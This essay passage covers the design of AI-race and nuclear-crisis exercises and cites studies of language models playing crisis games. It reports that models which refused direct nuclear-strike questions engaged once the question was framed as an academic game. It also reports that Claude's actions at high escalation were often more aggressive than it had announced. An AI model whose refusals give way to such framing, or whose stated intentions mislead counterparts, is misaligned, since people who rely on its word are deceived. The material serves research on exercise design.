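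Labels affect language models too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a fictional dispute over resources. Several refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), adding a framing sentence to a crisis affected some models more than others, so one model's response to "race" may not predict another's.

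A designer can easily test whether the word "race" affects play by titling the briefing "the AI race" for half the teams and "the AI transition" for the other half, while keeping the rules identical. If the first group attacks or cheats more, the title has influenced the result.

### The menu of options

The options people are given can change what they are willing to do. The best evidence is from the Iran survey in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues. The table compares what respondents chose first, from a list with one nuclear strike option, with what they chose next, from a list with two.

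| First choice | Support for a strike | Option added | Support for either strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground war or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | A strike killing 2 million | 32.2% |
| Ground war or a strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | A strike killing 100,000 | 40.0% |

Adding the larger strike as an option hardly changed overall support for using nuclear weapons, but adding the smaller one raised it by more than 12 percentage points. Both groups answered twice, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the rise. In the second group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One described it as "kind of like a bargain". Another 259 switched from the larger strike to the smaller one, so the new option also reduced the number of deaths many respondents were prepared to cause. A few people stopped supporting any nuclear strike after seeing the two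 strikes together.

In an AI exercise, a team that would never bomb a rival's data centre may agree to sabotage it if the two options appear side by side. A designer who adds sabotage to give players a moderate choice may therefore end up with more attacks.

Listing an option for restraint seems to have the opposite effect. In Sharon Weiner's survey experiment, mentioned earlier, fewer people launched when the list included an option not to. According to Scientific American, the people who changed would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that they had wanted to refuse all the strikes but didn't think of it under pressure. The published accounts give no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente recommend putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same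 page and in the same format as the strikes.

Players may not choose restraint in a game that penalises it, even when it is listed as an option. Payne's menu had 30 options, including eight concessions ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of the eight in 21 games. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. People behaved similarly in Intelligence Rising, where no leading team delayed deployment for safety even though facilitators usually offered the choice. A team that pauses in such a race may lose the game, whereas Weiner's respondents lost no points by declining to launch. A designer who wants to know whether players would pause should therefore list that option and let players succeed by choosing it.

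### Deadlines and the last turn

Designers can create time pressure by giving players only a few minutes to decide, which leaves less time for discussion. They can also create it by telling players which turn will be the last. This changes the incentives, because on that turn a team that is behind has no later chance to recover and a team that attacks need not fear a reply.

Payne's deadlines were of the second type. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The table gives the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in each scenario, on a scale where 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

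| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing said | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies will defect if you look weak | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | A rising power is challenging the leading one | 175–450 |
| Minerals | Turn 15 | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline takes everything | 450–725 |
| Standoff | Turn 12 | Each day of inaction helps the opponent | 850–950 |
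| Regime survival | Turn 20 | Defeat means the end of your political system | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | Turn 15 | The side that hesitates faces annihilation | 950–1,000 |

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings, so the effect can't be attributed to the deadlines alone, as Payne acknowledges. The minerals scenario is the most useful for judging an AI race, because it threatens neither the regime nor the country's survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in it, possibly because of the deadline, the winner-takes-all prize or both. Claude escalated to much the same level with and without deadlines, which is another reason not to generalise from one model to human players.

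People responded less strongly to a known ending in SIGNAL, the online game described earlier, where they used nuclear weapons only slightly more often in the last round than in earlier rounds. Most participants launched in the Nuclear Biscuit, which had a short time limit, but its other features could have caused many of those launches. A designer could measure the effect of a short time limit by giving some teams ten minutes to decide and others an hour.

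When a game ends also affects what players learn. If a race exercise ends as soon as one team deploys its AI, the winners never face the consequences, and they may leave thinking about how they won rather than what they built. Two more turns would show them some consequences, though these would be the designer's guesses. The organiser can prevent last-minute gambles by ending the game at random. If each turn after the sixth has a one-in-four chance of being the last, no team can safely plan an attack for the final move.

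### The odds of disaster

Survey respondents become more cautious when a briefing states the danger. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a summary by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, describes two survey experiments in which support for nuclear strikes fell when respondents were explicitly told of a risk of retaliation, and when they read vivid descriptions of what the weapons do.

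Players in a game may pay less attention to such figures. Lamparth and colleagues told each human team, at random, that a new AI-enabled weapon was more or less accurate and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither accuracy nor training made a detectable difference to the rules the teams recommended for using the weapon. Whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo did affect the teams' later choices. The study had only 48 teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy. Even so, a designer should not assume that a probability in the briefing will influence players as much as a hostile opponent does.

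A rule that adds accidents can make players seem more willing to escalate than they are. In Payne's games, every action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe by accident. At 10 per cent, a player taking ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident worsened a less extreme choice. Someone who read only the final results would think the model had chosen all-out war.

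Payne also made accidents more likely when a model rated the risk of miscalculation as high. This rule would tend to make a model's warnings come true even if the model had no skill at judging danger. An AI exercise could have the same flaw if teams that call a system unsafe face worse odds when they deploy it. Players would then leave more confident in their own judgement than the game justified.

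### Promises that players can check

In an exercise where two teams can agree to pause AI development, a team might value the pause at 10 if its rival complies and −30 if the rival secretly races ahead, with no agreement worth 0. If the team thinks its rival will comply with probability c, pausing is worthwhile when 10c − 30(1 − c) > 0, so c must be above 0.75. If the designers add inspectors who catch 80 per cent of cheating early enough for the team to resume work without loss, the expected loss from a rival's cheating falls from 30 to 6. Pausing is then worthwhile when 10c − 6(1 − c) > 0, so c need only exceed 0.375. The calculation leaves out the team's own temptation to cheat, which inspection should also reduce.

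A game without inspection makes a pause in AI development look naive even to fairly trusting players. If their agreements keep collapsing, they may conclude that rivals can't cooperate on AI, even though the designer gave them no way to check compliance. A game with perfect inspection would make cooperation look too easy. No study described here has varied verification in an AI exercise with human players.

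In Payne's games, AI players could see one another's past behaviour but could not verify what a rival was about to do. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels most were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record, but Payne reports that they failed to adapt. A rival's record of keeping its word may therefore be a poor substitute for a way to verify its plans when the stakes rise.

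### What people may learn from AI opponents and advisers

Designers can increasingly use a language model to play the rival. A human player who practised against Payne's models would find that threats seldom work. The opposing model de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after an action at the nuclear level, and 18 per cent of the time after actual nuclear use. If the player took these figures as a guide to real governments, she would think threats unlikely to work and should become more reluctant to make them. But she might also expect to be attacked, which could make her more willing to strike first.

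The model may also give an inaccurate impression of the country it represents. All the models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* except Claude chose nuclear options most often when acting for North Korea, while Claude did so more often for France and Pakistan. A player could mistake either pattern for insight into a foreign government. Changing the character's description may not help. Lamparth and colleagues told their models that a team was made up entirely of strict pacifists or entirely of aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. A player who faced both kinds of team might conclude that a leader's character doesn't matter.

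AI teammates could lead people to expect too much agreement. The simulated players in Lamparth's AI-generated dialogues made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers asked for more argument. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may play these roles better, so organisers should test the model they plan to use.

An AI adviser may affect players mainly by making them surer of what they already think. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. Participants tended to trust the AI when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it didn't. One said that it "gave us confidence", while another complained of not knowing what it was optimising for. These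 are participants' reflections from one workshop, and the report does not measure how much their confidence changed.

The workshop also tried a possible remedy, which was to warn players about where bias might enter the decision. Each group played the crisis three times, first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes and cyberattacks, and finally with the warnings added. Because every group already knew the scenario when it received the warnings, any improvement could have come from practice. Giving some groups the warnings first would separate the effect of the warnings from that of practice.

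### One race under two sets of rules

In the following example, only the objective and the odds of disaster vary. Two teams run rival national AI programmes. The leading team can deploy its new system now or spend a turn testing it. Testing would make the system safe, but the rival has a 40 per cent chance of deploying a safe system in the meantime.

In the "first place" version, the first team to deploy gets 100 points if its system is safe, and the other team gets nothing. An untested system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which case both teams get nothing. In the "safe arrival" version, both teams get 100 points if the first system deployed is safe, and an untested system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows the leading team's expected points in these two versions, and in two more with the odds of disaster swapped.

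| Objective | Chance of disaster | Deploy now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 5% | 95 | 60 |
| First place | 30% | 70 | 60 |
| Safe arrival | 5% | 95 | 100 |
| Safe arrival | 30% | 70 | 100 |

A team that wants points should test in the safe-arrival version. In the first-place version, it should deploy at once unless the chance of disaster exceeds 40 per cent. An observer who saw one group test and the other deploy at once might think they had different attitudes to risk, when both were only trying to score points.

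The odds should have more influence on what players believe afterwards. Nineteen out of twenty teams that rush in the first-place version will avoid a disaster, so they may conclude that untested systems are usually safe. Players in the safe-arrival version have read that the danger is 30 per cent, but if they all test, none of them will see a disaster. They may also learn that waiting has no downside, because they get full points if the rival succeeds, but that lesson is as artificial as the 5 per cent risk.

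| What might change | After "first place" | After "safe arrival" | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Untested systems seem safer, and rivals seem unlikely to wait | Untested systems seem more dangerous, and rivals seem more patient | Ask for the odds in a new scenario |
| Risk attitude | Little change | Little change | Offer choices with fixed odds |
| Norms | Deploying without tests seems normal | Deploying without tests seems irresponsible | Ask who would refuse to skip tests even if success were certain |

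These are only predictions, and I am least confident in the one about norms, because a player who rushed and caused a disaster might become stricter about testing. The two original versions differ in both objective and odds, so comparing only those two would not show which had caused a difference. A researcher should instead assign teams at random to all four combinations of objective and odds, and ask about beliefs again after the debrief. If players still think untested systems are safer once they know that the designer invented the 5 per cent risk, the debrief has not corrected what they learned from the game.

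### Exercises about misuse

In an exercise about AI misuse, the designer usually decides in advance that someone will use AI to cause serious harm. Players who know this have little reason to oppose restrictions, and may come to think such attacks are more likely than they are. Some sessions could include a false alarm, or a threat that never develops, while restrictions on the technology visibly harm research and business. Players would then have to decide without knowing whether emergency measures will prove justified.

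If players can only ban a model or do nothing, their support for a ban may be weak evidence of what they would prefer. The exercise could also let them limit access, investigate the suspects or prepare the emergency services. Players need to know how severe the threat is, how fast it is developing and how sure the government is of who is responsible, but they don't need technical detail about how to cause harm. A specialist can check that the scenario is plausible and remove anything that would help an attacker.

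### Safeguards for players and designers

Organisers should publish the scoring rules and the odds of disaster before play, with a sentence on where each number came from. "We chose 30 per cent to make the decision difficult" is enough. Players who have had a run of safe outcomes may ignore a warning that comes only in the debrief. If surprise is essential, organisers can seal the odds in an envelope and open it as soon as play ends.

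The rules also need outside review, preferably by one person who thinks the designer exaggerates the danger and another who thinks the designer understates it. Each reviewer can propose different odds, and the organiser can run some sessions with each set. Designers can also check whether the rules produce some results whatever the players choose. Lamparth and colleagues compared their players' answers with answers chosen at random, and a designer can similarly have a computer make random moves in several hundred games. If those games end in catastrophe as often as games with human players, the catastrophes are poor evidence about human judgement.

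Players should change roles, so that someone who has led a company racing to deploy AI later plays the rival or the regulator. In the experiments with PeaceMaker, players tended to become more critical of the side they played against. Rotation might offset this, although the studies did not test it. The role of final decision-maker should rotate too. In the surveys that World BEYOND WAR describes, support for a nuclear strike was higher when the decision was the president's than when it was the respondent's own, so people who only play advisers may be too relaxed about what they recommend. Designers should also let a colleague adjudicate games whose rules they wrote.

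In the debrief, players can list what happened and note how much of it came from the rules. Payne's tournament shows how this might look.

| What happened | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| More forceful actions won territory | The rules said they would |
| GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice | The accident rule worsened a less extreme choice |
| No model made a concession | The models chose this, but the rules and briefings penalised weakness |
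| GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines | The model chose this, but those games also had more alarming briefings |

The game's designers should fill in the same sheet separately. Before the first session, they should also write down which results would make them less worried about an AI race, and after the last session they should check whether any of those results occurred.
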